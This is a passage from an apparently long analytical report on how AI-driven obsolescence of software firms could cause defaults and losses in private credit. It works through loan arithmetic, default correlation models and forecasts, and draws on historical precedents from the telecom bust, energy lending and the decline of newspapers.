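
| $ million | Before | 20% of customers leave | Prices fall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Costs | 65 | 59.8 | 65 |
| EBITDA | 35 | 20.2 | 15 |
| Interest coverage | 1.67 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
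| Value at 14 times EBITDA | 490 | 283 | 210 |
| Value at 7 times EBITDA | 245 | 141 | 105 |
| Lender's loss at 7 times EBITDA | None | 33% | 50% |

If customers leave but buyers still pay 14 times EBITDA for the firm, it is worth well over its debt. If the multiple halves but earnings hold, the firm is worth $245 million, which still covers the debt. If both happen, the lender loses a third of the loan. Obsolescence tends to cause both, because buyers pay less for earnings they expect to shrink.

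It is hard to say how far the multiple would fall. Under the valuation formula used earlier, a buyer who wants a 10% return and pays 14 times EBITDA expects earnings to grow by about 3% a year, while one who pays 7 times expects them to shrink by about 4%. So the multiple can halve without any panic if buyers lower their growth forecasts by seven percentage points. A buyer who expected earnings to fall 10% a year would pay only 5 times EBITDA, and the lender would lose over half the loan.

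Share prices suggest a smaller fall in the multiple so far. Software shares lost about 30% in the winter of 2025–26. A cut of that size would take the multiple from 14 to 9.8, and the lender would lose about 6% after the customers left. A supervisor who uses a multiple of 7 is therefore assuming a much larger fall than in that sell-off, which is reasonable for a stress test as long as the supervisor states the assumption.

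The same 20% fall in revenue does little damage in a recession. If revenue returns after two years, the firm has fallen $0.8 million short in each year, and the lender can add the shortfall to the debt. Even if buyers then pay only ten times EBITDA, the firm is worth $350 million against a debt of about $212 million.

### Why default comes late

A firm with coverage below 1 can avoid default for a time by drawing on its cash. With $10 million in the bank, this borrower could cover a gap of $0.8 million a year for more than twelve years. But EBITDA leaves out tax and investment. If these cost $5 million a year, the gap is $5.8 million and the cash lasts less than two years. The supervisor therefore needs to know the firm's cash balance and investment budget almost as much as its revenue.

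The lender can also postpone the default, for example by taking half of the interest in kind. The firm then pays $10.5 million a year in cash out of $20.2 million of EBITDA, so its cash coverage is 1.9, higher than before it lost a fifth of its revenue. But the debt grows by 5% a year and reaches $243 million after three years. If the firm has by then spent the cash it saved and is still worth $141 million, the lender loses 42% of what it is owed instead of 33%.

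Avalos and colleagues give this as one reason the payment record of software loans may look reassuring for too long. Covenant breaches should alert lenders earlier, but lenders often waive them.

Waivers are sensible for a firm in a temporary slump, but they are expensive on the medium path in the previous section, where revenue shrinks by about 10% a year. After two years, the borrower's EBITDA is about $20 million, and a sale at seven times EBITDA would bring the lender $140 million. If the lender waits three more years, it collects about $25 million in interest and is left with a firm worth about $20 million. The real outcome should be less bad, because managers would cut fixed costs in the meantime. The lender would also need a buyer who does not expect the decline to continue to get $140 million, which is a reason to sell before the decline is obvious.

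Small companies deserve a closer look because their earnings are less stable. Among borrowers with $10 million to $20 million of EBITDA, 18% have lost more than a quarter of it since their loans began, compared with 8% in the middle of the market, according to Noto. At the end of 2025, the default rate was 11.7% for borrowers with EBITDA below $25 million and 2.4% for the largest, according to Fitch figures cited by UBS. The borrower in the worked example has lost 42% of its EBITDA, so it is already worse off than most small borrowers.

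### The refinancing peak

Many borrowers will get through the next year or two in these ways and then have to repay the whole loan. Almost none can repay it from earnings, so they will need a new loan or a buyer.

The loan can default at maturity even in a milder case, where the borrower has lost only 10% of its revenue and has never been short of cash or missed a payment. EBITDA is then $27.6 million and coverage is 1.3. A new lender willing to lend six times EBITDA offers $166 million, so the private equity owner would have to put in the other $44 million needed to repay the existing loan. If buyers still pay 14 times EBITDA, the owner will put in the money, because its shares would be worth about $220 million. If they pay 7 times, its shares would be worth only $28 million, and it is better off handing the firm to the existing lender.

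Interest rates make this harder. Traded software loans now yield 13%. At that rate, refinancing all $210 million would cost $27.3 million a year in interest, almost exactly the firm's EBITDA.

Morgan Stanley estimates that 11% of software loans mature by the end of 2027 and another 20% in 2028, according to a summary in AllMind AI's *A 'significant' private credit shakeout on par with Covid losses is coming*. Tony Yoseloff, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner, told a Hong Kong conference in November that private credit was in more trouble than public markets, partly because so much debt falls due in 2027 and 2028, 金融界 reported.

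The larger peak in software loan maturities is in 2028, but refinancing decisions start in 2027. Companies normally negotiate at least a year before a loan matures, because auditors and customers start to worry once the debt is due within twelve months. Chittum (2026), in *JPMorgan's M&A chief sees softer 2027*, reported the bank's view that by the second half of 2027 some private equity firms may have to stop waiting for a better time to sell. If many owners of software firms try to sell at once, lenders will learn from the prices what their collateral is worth.

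Prices of traded loans already show pressure. JPMorgan strategists counted $139.8 billion of US leveraged loans trading at 80 cents on the dollar or less in October, nearly 90% more than a year earlier, according to 金融界's *美国杠杆贷款市场压力升温* (2026). Technology companies accounted for 39% of that total. Software companies have more than $100 billion of debt yet to mature. Not every loan trading at a discount will default. For example, ignoring interest, a price of 60 cents would be consistent with a 63% chance of default if lenders recovered 36 cents on the dollar on defaulted loans.

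Avalos and colleagues found that software loans don't come due sooner than loans to other sectors, which is a fair reply to the more alarming headlines. But a software firm whose loan matures in 2028 may have more trouble refinancing than a dental chain would, because most lenders may want to lend less to the software sector.

The same point weakens the consultancy Ankura's argument that a manager who feared AI could stop making software loans and let the existing ones run off over three or four years, without a fire sale. That works for one manager because other lenders refinance the borrowers, but if every manager does it, nobody is left to refinance them and the loans do not run off. Ankura also expects loans to end "in a sale process, not a bankruptcy", which requires buyers. Deals were picking up in February, but by September uncertainty about interest rates and inflation had slowed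 mergers and acquisitions, according to bangkokbiznews' *Private Credit 'เบี้ยวหนี้' ทำสถิติใหม่ ผิดนัดชำระในสหรัฐพุ่งแตะ 6.3%* (2026).

### Recoveries when the whole industry is in trouble

The best buyer for a failed software firm is usually another software firm, which can move the customers onto its own product and dismiss the duplicate staff. When the whole industry is in trouble, the other firms are short of money too, and the seller has to accept a lower offer from an outsider who knows the business less well.

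Acharya, Bharath and Srinivasan (2007) tested this idea in *Does Industry-wide Distress Affect Defaulted Firms?*, using US defaults from 1982 to 1999. They treated an industry as distressed if its median stock had fallen by 30% or more in the year of the default. Creditors of defaulted firms in distressed industries recovered about 10 to 15 cents less on the dollar. The assets could have become less productive, so they also tested whether a lack of buyers mattered. Recoveries were lower where the surviving firms in the industry had little cash, especially where other industries could not easily use the assets.

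Software fits that description fairly well, since a billing system's code is of little use outside billing. The fall in software shares in the winter of 2025–26 was also close to the 30% threshold. But some natural buyers are very rich, and a large software or AI company might buy a failed firm for its customers even if it has no use for the code. Lenders to a hospital billing firm can probably expect such an offer, while lenders to a copywriting tool probably can't, because a competitor could easily win its customers without buying the firm.

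If recoveries are low because buyers lack cash, a lender that can hold the firm for a few years may get a better price, but waiting increases the loss if the product is obsolete. The 2007 estimates mix industries in both situations, so subtracting 10 to 15 cents on the dollar from a normal recovery is a reasonable minimum for a test of obsolescence.

Little is known about recoveries on software loans because so few have defaulted. Houlihan Lokey's third-quarter report does not analyse what lenders recover when troubled borrowers restructure, even in healthcare, where defaults are common. The nearest current figure is for all leveraged loans. J.P. Morgan Asset Management put their recoveries at about 36 cents on the dollar in September, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027* (2026). The lender in the worked example recovered 67 cents,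 which is generous by comparison. It would recover only 36 cents if it sold the firm for 3.7 times its reduced EBITDA. Telecom loans after 2001 are the usual precedent for recoveries that poor.

Seniority, which lenders often cite as protection, means being paid before other creditors, so it helps only if there are other creditors. Suppose the $210 million consisted of a $140 million senior loan and a $70 million junior loan. At a value of $141 million, the senior lender would get everything back and the junior lender almost nothing. In much of private credit, a single loan replaces both, so the lender bears all losses beyond the owner's equity. EconoTimes notes that some restructurings also weaken existing creditors' protection by moving them down the order of repayment or taking away pledged collateral.

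### Many borrowers at once

Most lenders want to estimate losses for the whole portfolio as well as for each borrower. The standard tool is a one-factor model, which the Basel rules also use to set capital for banks that estimate their own PDs. The model treats each borrower's financial health as the sum of a factor shared by all borrowers and a factor specific to that borrower, both normally distributed. A borrower defaults if its health falls below a threshold chosen so that its average default rate equals its PD. The correlation ρ (rho) sets the weight of the shared factor. At ρ = 0 borrowers default independently, and at ρ = 1 they all default or none do.

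Now set the shared factor to a value so bad that it occurs in only one year in 100. The share of borrowers that default is

Stressed PD = N( (N⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × N⁻¹(0.99)) / √(1 − ρ) )

N gives the probability of a result below a given point on the bell curve, and N⁻¹ does the reverse. For a PD of 5%, N⁻¹(PD) is −1.64, and N⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With ρ at 0.15, the top of the fraction is −1.64 + 0.90 = −0.74. Dividing by 0.92 gives −0.81, and N(−0.81) is 21%.

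| Average PD | Stressed PD, ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 15% | 23% |
| 5% | 21% | 29% | 41% |
| 10% | 34% | 45% | 60% |

Raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.40 roughly doubles the stressed default rate, which can decide whether a fund survives. A software-only fund with the same thin cushion as the 104 heavily indebted funds that Berg and Lee identified would wipe out its investors if its assets fell by 19%. If lenders recover 36 cents on the dollar, a 21% default rate costs the fund 13% of its assets and a 41% rate costs it 26%, so its own creditors lose money only in the high-correlation case.

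Correlation is the input that the data constrain least. Estimating it requires years in which many borrowers failed together, and subscription software has had none. A highly correlated portfolio also has low default rates in most years, because its bad years are rare and very bad. With a PD of 5%, the median annual default rate is 1.7% at ρ = 0.40, compared with 3.7% at ρ = 0.15. Fitch's latest software default rate is 0.6%. If the true PD were 5%, a rate that low would occur in about one year in three at ρ = 0.40 and one in 24 at ρ = 0.15. The low default rate could therefore mean that software loans are safe, or that they are dangerous and tend to fail together.

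Values of ρ taken from other sources are not much help. The Basel formula sets ρ at about 0.13 for a large company with a PD of 5%. It lowers ρ as PD rises because it assumes that weak firms mostly fail for reasons specific to them. That assumption is a poor fit for an industry whose customers are all trying the same AI tools. Share-price correlations are available for listed firms, but they vary with investor sentiment, and private borrowers have no share prices.

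The average PD is also uncertain, though easier to improve. Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, trained six kinds of model to predict which Chinese listed companies would get into trouble two years later. They repeatedly dropped the oldest year of data and retested. Models trained on recent years beat models trained on the full history back to 2007, but a single year was too little. Adding measures of AI adoption, such as AI terms in annual reports, improved the predictions, though most of the predictive power came from ordinary financial ratios. They left out software firms, where AI was already standard. For software lending, the recent years were also good years, so training a default model on recent data would not make it reliable.

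A written scenario avoids part of the problem. If the supervisor specifies how much revenue each group of borrowers loses, the path already includes the common shock, and the lender can calculate defaults firm by firm, as in the worked example. The lender can then use the one-factor formula to check the total. If the firm-by-firm calculation gives 15% defaults among exposed firms and the formula gives 41%, the difference needs to be explained.

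### UBS's aggressive case

The best-known public estimate comes from UBS strategists. On 2 February 2026 they wrote that an "aggressive" AI disruption could raise US default rates to 13% in private credit, 8% in leveraged loans and 4% in high-yield bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI* (2026). UBS estimated that up to 35% of the $1.7 trillion private credit market was exposed to AI, mainly through technology and services companies.

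Later that month, UBS put private credit defaults at 3% to 5%. A rough check is to assume that the unexposed 65% of the market kept defaulting at 4%. About 30% of the exposed loans would then have to default for the total to reach 13%. In the one-factor model, loans with a PD of 5% and a correlation of 0.25 would have a default rate that high in roughly one year in 100, which is severe but not absurd. The published figures do not show how much revenue UBS assumed that borrowers would lose, and without that assumption a supervisor can't reuse the forecast as a scenario.

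Within the month UBS raised the three figures to 15%, 10% and 6%, according to Financial Planning's *Private credit fears deepen with UBS warning of 15% defaults*. Its strategists named rapid AI disruption as a clearer trigger. In Bloomberg's *UBS Now Sees Private Credit Defaults Reaching 15% in Worst Case* (2026), they described the most acute risk as "a sector-specific shock triggering cascading defaults". Borrowers' accounts had changed little in three weeks, so the revision mostly reflects how quickly opinion about AI was changing.

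Other forecasters expect less, though they are often answering a different question:

| Forecaster, 2026 | Market | Default rate | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, February | Leveraged loans | Up to 2.5% | Baseline |
| UBS, late February | Private credit | Up to 15% | Worst case |
| UBS, late February | Leveraged loans | Up to 10% | Worst case |
| Morgan Stanley, March | Direct lending | 8% | Forecast |
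| JPMorgan, November | Leveraged loans | 4.5% in 2027, 4.75% in 2028 | Forecast |

The UBS baseline, which Thairath reported from an interview, has held up. EconoTimes put the leveraged-loan default rate at 1.96% in October. Morgan Stanley's reasoning was closer to the worked borrower example. In Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026), the bank's analysts wrote that software loans had the highest leverage and lowest coverage of any major sector, and that problems would surface as the loans came due. They also conceded that AI had not yet materially hurt borrowers. JPMorgan's forecast covers all borrowers and all causes of default, with AI as one risk among several.

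The rating agency KBRA is the least worried. It calls the AI risk to software companies that borrow from direct lenders "diffuse and manageable" and expects a modest rise in defaults, concentrated among exposed borrowers whose loans mature soon. It thinks most borrowers have the time and money to adapt. KBRA rates many of these lenders, so it knows the loans well but also has some commercial interest in the conclusion.

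Lenders objected strongly to the UBS figure. Mike Arougheti, chief executive of Ares, called it "absolutely wrong" and irresponsible, and complained that the people who produced it had never worked in the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arougheti Calls 15% Private Debt Default Forecast ‘Wrong’* (2026). These objections don't rebut a worst-case estimate, which is supposed to be unlikely. David Golub of Golub Capital was more measured in August. He thought the press's predictions of disaster and his competitors' denials were both inaccurate, and expected an ordinary credit cycle with winners and losers, 龙 reported.

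The investor Dan Loeb, who was about to launch a BDC, made a better argument. He expected many software loans to be impaired but pointed out that they are only part of each portfolio. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If 15% of private credit defaulted in one year and lenders recovered 36 cents on the dollar, they would lose 9.6% of their loans, about as much as a year's interest. An average fund with little debt would survive that. In the same scenario, about 35% of the exposed loans would default and lenders would lose about 23% of the value of those loans, more than the thinly funded software lender above could bear.

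The lenders' other defence is that covenants let them step in early. Avalos and colleagues list this among the features that should support recoveries, but say several recent failures cast doubt on the quality of the covenants. In the worked example, the firm would breach a covenant capping debt at eight times EBITDA once it had lost 12% of its revenue. Selling the firm at that point for seven times EBITDA would return 88% of the loan instead of 67%. To recover the extra amount, the lender would have to take over a company that is still paying its interest in full, and so far most lenders in that position have preferred to amend the loan.

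## What earlier technology busts did to lenders

Subscription software firms have never defaulted in large numbers, so a supervisor has to take default and recovery rates from other industries. The telecom bust of 2000–2003 is the closest large precedent, because new technology made the industry's product much cheaper while its companies were heavily in debt.

### Cheaper calls and a trillion dollars of debt

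Telecom companies worldwide borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001, according to *International Financial Risk Management*, a 2002 speech by Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan. They spent much of it on fibre-optic networks and, in Europe, on licences for third-generation mobile phones. Lenders considered the debt safe because the companies' share prices were high enough that they could sell new shares to repay it. Lenders to software firms take similar comfort from a low loan-to-value ratio.

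Net income at US telecom service firms fell by an estimated 80% in 2001, even though demand was growing. In June 2002 an economist at the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, put the growth in worldwide demand for communication at 7% to 15% a year (Gabriel (2002), in *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future*). But a 1996 law had opened the US industry to new competitors, many of them built networks, and long-distance prices kept falling. Only 2% to 5% of the fibre in the United States was carrying any traffic. The closest AI scenario is therefore a price war, which cheap programming could start even if people use more software than before.

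Gabriel doubted that the bandwidth glut was real and thought a shortage might soon follow, but a later shortage would have done little to help companies pay the interest they owed in 2002.

The damage also reached suppliers. New orders for communications equipment fell from $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001, and equipment makers cut about 60,000 jobs in 2001, a fifth of the total. A software scenario should include the companies that sell to software firms, some of which are software firms themselves.

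Cable television looked safer because households pay by subscription and are slow to cancel in hard times. US cable revenue still grew by 12% in 2001, but the cable companies Adelphia and NTL both defaulted in 2002. Adelphia faced allegations of fraud, but both companies also had more debt than their subscribers could support, so steady subscription income is not enough to make a borrower safe.

### How much debt defaulted

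Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, measured defaults on US and Canadian high-yield bonds (bonds from companies with weak credit ratings). In 2002, $96.9 billion of the $757 billion outstanding defaulted, a rate of 12.8%. The rate was 9.8% in 2001, and the median annual rate for 1971–2002 was 1.8%. Telecom and other communications companies made up 26 of the 112 defaulting companies but more than half of the defaulted debt.

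The largest default was by WorldCom, a long-distance company that filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. Without it, that year's default rate would have been 9.3%. The Global Treasurer's *Global Bond Default Rate Declined In July, Gradual Improvement Expected* (2002) reports a figure of $23.2 billion for WorldCom's bonds from the rating agency Moody's, while Altman and Bana put it at about $30 billion. Moody's listed WorldCom's subsidiaries separately, which probably explains most of the gap.

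Moody's default rate counts companies, and its global rate for issuers with weak ratings fell from 10.6% in 2001 to 8.3% at the end of 2002, according to Investment Executive. Altman and Bana's default rate, which counts dollars, rose over the same period because the companies that failed in 2002 were bigger. Software lending is concentrated in large loans that several BDCs share, so a supervisor should weight defaults by loan size.

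WorldCom also shows how little notice lenders may get. Its bonds were rated A-, well within investment grade, before agencies began to cut the rating. They reached junk status in May 2002, the company admitted in June that its accounts were wrong, and it defaulted in July. Altman and Bana wrote that WorldCom did not look like a failing company on their measures, even after correcting for the false earnings, though it had long looked like a junk-rated one. They thought it failed because it lost credibility and could no longer refinance its debt. A software firm could fail the same way in 2028 without any fraud if lenders stopped believing that its customers would stay.

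Many of the loans that went bad were also recent. Altman and Bana blame lax lending in 1996–98 for a wave of early defaults, and in 1999 and 2000 more than two thirds of defaults came within three years of issue. The software loans of 2020–22 are already older than that, which is mildly reassuring. But software defaults would come later, because most software borrowers have earnings, whereas many telecom start-ups had no profits and ran out of cash quickly.

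Europe had a worse 2002 than the United States. European companies had €43.7 billion of high-yield bonds outstanding at the start of the year, and €17.7 billion of them, or 40.5%, defaulted by the end of it. Telecom companies accounted for well over 90% of those defaults. This is the closest historical case to a fund that lends only to software firms, and the default rate is almost the same as the 41% that the one-factor model gave for a PD of 5% and a correlation of 0.40. That makes the high-correlation case look more plausible, although the European market was so small that a few big issuers could move the rate a long way.

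### What creditors got back

Bondholders recovered very little on defaulted bonds as defaults mounted. They recovered 21 cents on the dollar in 2001, against an average of 40 cents over the previous two decades, according to *Defaults hit new record levels, says Moody's*. Altman and Bana put the 2002 figure at about 25 cents for all companies and 16.6 cents for communications firms.

These figures are mostly bond prices from soon after default, when sellers far outnumbered buyers. By the end of 2002, the face value of defaulted and distressed US debt had reached $942 billion. WorldCom's bonds were worth 12 to 14 cents on the dollar after the default, but most of its bondholders who waited until the company left bankruptcy in 2004 received about 36 cents, in new bonds and shares. Recoveries also rose across the market, and in 2003 Moody's reported that they were approaching 40% again, according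 to Investment Executive's *Recovery rates for defaulted corporate bonds bounce back in 2003*.

A lender that held WorldCom's debt for two years recovered nearly three times as much as one that sold at once. A stress test should therefore check whether each lender could hold troubled debt instead of selling it immediately. Waiting raised recoveries on WorldCom's debt because people kept using the company's network, which would not happen with a software product that customers are abandoning.

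A supervisor would also need to adjust the bond figures before applying them to private credit. Most bonds are unsecured, and bank loans usually recover more because they are backed by collateral. But many private loans have no junior debt beneath them to absorb losses. For such a loan to a firm with a failing product, a recovery of 17 to 36 cents on the dollar seems a reasonable severe case. If 40% of a software-only fund's loans defaulted in one year and it recovered 25 cents on the dollar on those loans, it would lose 30% of its assets, well above the 19% that would wipe out the investors in the thinly funded example.

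### Why shareholders lost so much more

Greenspan said that falling share prices had cost US investors about $8 trillion by November 2002. About $160 billion of high-yield debt defaulted in 2001 and 2002, and at a recovery of 25 cents on the dollar, creditors lost $120 billion. Bank examiners classified another $28 billion or so of large shared loans as losses in those two years. Together, these losses were less than 2% of what shareholders lost.

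Shareholders take losses first, but that explains only part of the gap between their losses and those of lenders. Many internet companies had raised their money by selling shares and owed almost nothing, so their failures hurt few lenders. Some of the biggest falls in market value were at companies that never came near default. Cisco, which made network equipment, lost more than four fifths of its value and had almost no debt.

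Private equity firms bought many of today's exposed software companies with borrowed money, so lenders would bear a larger share of any fall in value than they did in the dot-com bust. In the worked example, where a firm loses 20% of its customers and its multiple halves, its value drops from $490 million to $141 million. The owner loses $280 million and the lender $69 million, a ratio of about four to one. In the dot-com bust, the ratio was more than 50 to one. A supervisor who used that older ratio to estimate loan losses from a fall in share prices would greatly understate them.

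### Why no large US bank failed

Every year, US supervisors review large loans shared by several lenders. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Bank Regulatory Agencies Find Adversely Rated Syndicated Loans Continue to Increase* (2002) gives the results for the worst year of the telecom bust. Examiners call a loan "classified" if it has well-defined weaknesses, which can include default, and label the worst classified loans "loss".

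| Telecom and cable loans, 2002 | Commitments | Classified | Marked as loss | Loss as share of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | $45.0 billion | 24.0% | $1.8 billion | 4.0% |
| Foreign banks | $60.0 billion | 25.0% | $3.2 billion | 5.3% |
| Nonbanks | $29.4 billion | 35.8% | $2.6 billion | 8.8% |
| All lenders | $134.4 billion | 27.0% | $7.6 billion | 5.7% |

The loss to US banks was small because telecom loans were only about 5% of their large shared loans. The $1.8 billion was 0.2% of the total. Software, by comparison, makes up between a fifth and a third of BDC investments, depending on the estimate. Examiners reviewed the loans in the second quarter of 2002, before WorldCom's bankruptcy, so the final losses were probably higher.

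Nonbanks did worst in this table, but part of the difference arises because the review counts every loan at face value, and some nonbanks had bought troubled loans at a discount. A fund that paid 50 cents on the dollar for a loan and recovered 40 would have lost 10 cents, but the review would still show the loan as badly impaired.

The speed of the deterioration matters more for a supervisor watching software loans. Only 1.5% of telecom and cable loans were classified in 2000 and 4% in 2001, when the average across all industries was 5.7%. So a year after telecom shares began to collapse, the loans still looked better than average, much as software loans do today. By 2002, the classified share of telecom and cable loans had risen to 27%. The examiners' watch list of loans with potential weaknesses was a better signal, since in 2001 it contained 7.3% of telecom loans, about twice the average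 for all industries. Today's equivalents are covenant breaches and PIK interest that lenders agreed to after making the loan.

Banks came through the whole downturn well, and San Francisco Fed (2003) found that their shares outperformed the market during the 2001 recession. In *Why Were Banks Better Off in the 2001 Recession?*, Schuermann attributed banks' resilience mostly to better risk management, including loan prices that followed risk more closely and the use of credit derivatives, which work like insurance against a borrower's default. Banks also had more capital, with equity at 9.2% of assets in 2002 compared with 6.8% in 1991.

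Banks were also lucky. The recession was mild, and the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which lowered their funding costs. The BIS's *73rd Annual Report*, published in 2003, adds that households kept borrowing and house prices kept rising, so banks earned enough on mortgages and consumer loans to cover their losses on companies. Pre-tax profits at the ten largest US banks in its data rose from 1.49% of assets in 2001 to 1.66% in 2002.

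Luck looks more important in hindsight than it did in 2004, because many of the same banks ran into severe trouble in 2008, when house prices fell, even though their risk management had supposedly improved. For a test of AI obsolescence, the most useful question is which of the favourable conditions would be present again. Banks now have more capital than they had then, and their direct exposure to software is modest. But central banks might not cut interest rates again if the rest of the economy were growing.

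### Insurers took more of the loss

Greenspan thought credit derivatives and similar tools had helped by moving losses from banks, which depend on short-term borrowing, to insurers and pension funds, whose obligations are long-term. He said many sellers of protection lost heavily but had enough capital to pay.

The transfer was large for a young market. In an autumn 2002 survey reported by the BIS, the rating agency Fitch found that US insurers and financial guarantors (companies that insure bonds) had sold about $271 billion more credit protection than they had bought. US banks were net buyers.

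Insurers also owned bonds directly. Moody's found that bond losses at the US life insurers it rated rose from 4.2% of their capital in 2001 to 7.3%, or $15.4 billion, in 2002 (ThinkAdvisor, 2003). A quarter of the insurers lost at least 11% of their capital in 2002, and the worst lost 47%. According to the BIS, a few smaller insurers failed, though losses on shares also hurt them.

A small position could matter because insurers hold many dollars of bonds for each dollar of capital. In June 2002, life insurers held about $5 billion of WorldCom bonds, which was only 0.3% of their bond portfolios, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Companies Assess WorldCom Exposure* (2002), but about 2.4% of the capital implied by the Moody's figures. Standard & Poor's put the whole insurance industry's losses on WorldCom at $6.3 billion in the first half of 2002 (domain-b's *WorldCom debacle affects US insurers*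 (2002)).

Some losses took a long time to appear. In April 2003, nine months after WorldCom failed, Moody's warned that many US life insurers still had substantial "unrecognized credit losses", ThinkAdvisor (2003) reported. Insurers had already taken losses on securities backed by pools of company debt, and Moody's expected more even after the economy recovered. A stress test based on the values insurers reported in 2002 would have overstated their assets, and reported values in private credit have the same problem now.

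Greenspan's argument that spreading risk makes the system safer holds only if the new owners can bear the loss. In 2002 they could, but in 2008 the US government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that had sold large amounts of credit protection, mostly linked to mortgages.

### What happened to other borrowers

WorldCom's failure made credit more expensive for companies that had nothing to do with telecoms. The BIS (2002) called the company's June restatement the most significant in a series of events that undermined investors' confidence, as people feared that other companies' accounts were wrong too. Spreads on corporate bonds widened sharply in July. According to the same review, issuance by US investment-grade companies practically stopped that month, and companies with weaker ratings had been shut out since May.

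The squeeze was short. The BIS reported a year later that credit spreads in mid-2002 had reached their highest levels in more than a decade, but that corporate bonds rallied strongly from late 2002 into 2003. Healthy companies that needed money in July 2002 were in trouble only if they could not wait until the end of the year to raise it.

The loan data show the same pattern. Telecom and cable accounted for three quarters of the increase in classified loans in the 2002 review, and classified loans fell in both financial services and professional services. Manufacturing was already weak, with 12% of its loans classified, but deteriorated little further.

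There is little evidence that the telecoms bust had lasting effects on unrelated borrowers, but the telecoms experience does not fully apply to private credit. Bond buyers returned within months in 2002 because they had money and prices were attractive. Software borrowers depend on a narrower group of lenders, and if those lenders face losses and withdrawals, the credit squeeze could last longer.

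### Energy lending and the slow decline of newspapers

Energy loans went bad just as telecom loans stopped getting worse, but for separate reasons. Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in December 2001, other traders lost the trust of their customers and lenders, and companies had built too many power plants. The share of loans to oil, gas, pipeline and utility companies that examiners classified rose from 1.9% in 2001 to 7.5% in 2002. GlobalCapital's *SNC Exam Shows Energy Weakness* (2003) reports that classified energy loans then rose by another $21.1 billion. If both reviews defined the sector the same way, that brought the total from $17.0 billion in 2002 to about $38 billion, or roughly 17% of the 2002 commitments.

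Energy loans deteriorated more slowly than telecom loans had, and somewhat less severely. Total classified energy loans still ended up slightly above the telecom peak of $36.3 billion, because banks had lent more to the energy sector to begin with. A supervisor would have seen the energy problem a year early in the watch list, which had more than doubled to 6.9% of energy loans by 2002.

The oil slump of 2014–16 shows how lenders can protect themselves when collateral has a market price. Oil fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, and more than 100 North American producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Banks lend to such companies against the estimated value of the oil in the ground and usually recalculate the limit twice a year, so they could reduce credit as prices fell. Oil was back above $50 by the end of 2016, which helped creditors who had taken over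 oil fields. A billing system's customer base has no market price, so a lender may not discover that its value has fallen until refinancing, when it is too late to cut the loan early.

Newspapers are a better example of an industry whose revenue never came back. US newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2020, as advertisers moved to the internet. That is about 10% a year, close to the medium path for software revenue, which assumes a 40% loss over five years. Income from readers held up much better, so many papers survived by shrinking.

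Newspaper companies with more debt failed sooner. A buyout at the end of 2007 left Tribune, which owned the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Los Angeles Times* and a group of television stations, with about $13 billion of debt. It filed for bankruptcy within a year. The financial crisis hastened the bankruptcy, but a company with that much debt in a shrinking industry could absorb few setbacks of any kind. Tribune stayed in bankruptcy for four years, and its senior lenders became its main owners. Private credit funds that take over software firms would also have to run a declining business, which few of them have done often.

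### How one failure raises a rival's borrowing costs

When a company fails, its assets come up for sale, and it can no longer buy anyone else's. Both effects lower the price a competitor's lender could get for similar assets, so the competitor's debt becomes riskier even if its business hasn't changed. Benmelech and Bergman called this the collateral channel and tested it on US airlines in *Bankruptcy and the Collateral Channel* (2011).

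Bankruptcies also tend to come when the whole industry is doing badly, which makes the effect hard to isolate. Airlines issue bonds backed by specific aircraft, and the documents list the models. Because airlines mostly buy models they already fly, a bond backed by a certain model loses potential buyers for its collateral if the airlines that fly that model go bankrupt, while a bond backed by a different model may lose none. If the same airline issued both bonds, bad news about that airline would affect both, so comparing them helps isolate the effect.

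The economists built two measures of this for each bond. The first is how many potential buyers of the aircraft securing the bond are bankrupt. The second, according to *Do bankrupt firms impose negative externalities on their non-bankrupt competitors?*, is the number of aircraft of the same model that bankrupt airlines operate, which might soon flood the market.

Spreads on airline bonds averaged 2.08 percentage points when no potential buyer of the collateral was bankrupt and 3.39 points when at least one was, according to *Bankruptcy and the Collateral Channel*, a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The raw gap of 1.31 points probably overstates the effect of a potential buyer's bankruptcy, because bankruptcies cluster in years when all airlines pay more to borrow. But the effect remained after the economists controlled for the year and for lasting differences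 between airlines and between bonds. It was larger for junior bonds, for bonds with a high loan-to-value ratio and for less profitable airlines.

The borrower in the worked example owes $210 million at 10%, so an extra 1.31 points would add $2.75 million a year to its interest. If it had already lost 20% of its customers, the higher rate would reduce its interest coverage from 0.96 to 0.85. It would start paying the higher rate only when it refinanced, which for many software firms means 2028 or 2029.

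It is unclear whether the effect would be stronger or weaker for software. *Collateral Pricing*, an earlier paper by the same economists, Benmelech and Bergman, found that airlines could borrow at lower spreads, and borrow a larger share of an aircraft's value, when other airlines could easily use the aircraft. Software has few alternative users, so losing one likely buyer could cost a lender a lot. But a software firm's rivals may gain some of its customers when it shuts down, if those customers still want to buy software, whereas a bankrupt airline's planes keep flying. A supervisor could reasonably run the test with and without an extra 1 to 1.5 percentage points on refinancing spreads once large software firms begin to fail.

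### Applying the precedents to software loans

Private equity ownership could make the outcome better or worse than in telecoms. An owner with money can support a company through a bad year, which WorldCom's thousands of small shareholders could not do. But the owner may walk away if its other companies need the money. Floating rates make software loans more sensitive to monetary policy than the fixed-rate bonds that made up most of the telecom defaults.

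Speed is the hardest difference to judge. Telecom loans went from healthy to 27% classified in two years, while newspapers took 15 years to lose four fifths of their advertising. AI tools need no trenches or licences, and customers can try them immediately, but existing contracts and the cost of moving data slow switching. A test should include at least one path as fast as the telecom bust and one as slow as the newspaper decline.

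| Episode | Default rates | Recoveries | Contagion | Where the comparison with software loans breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
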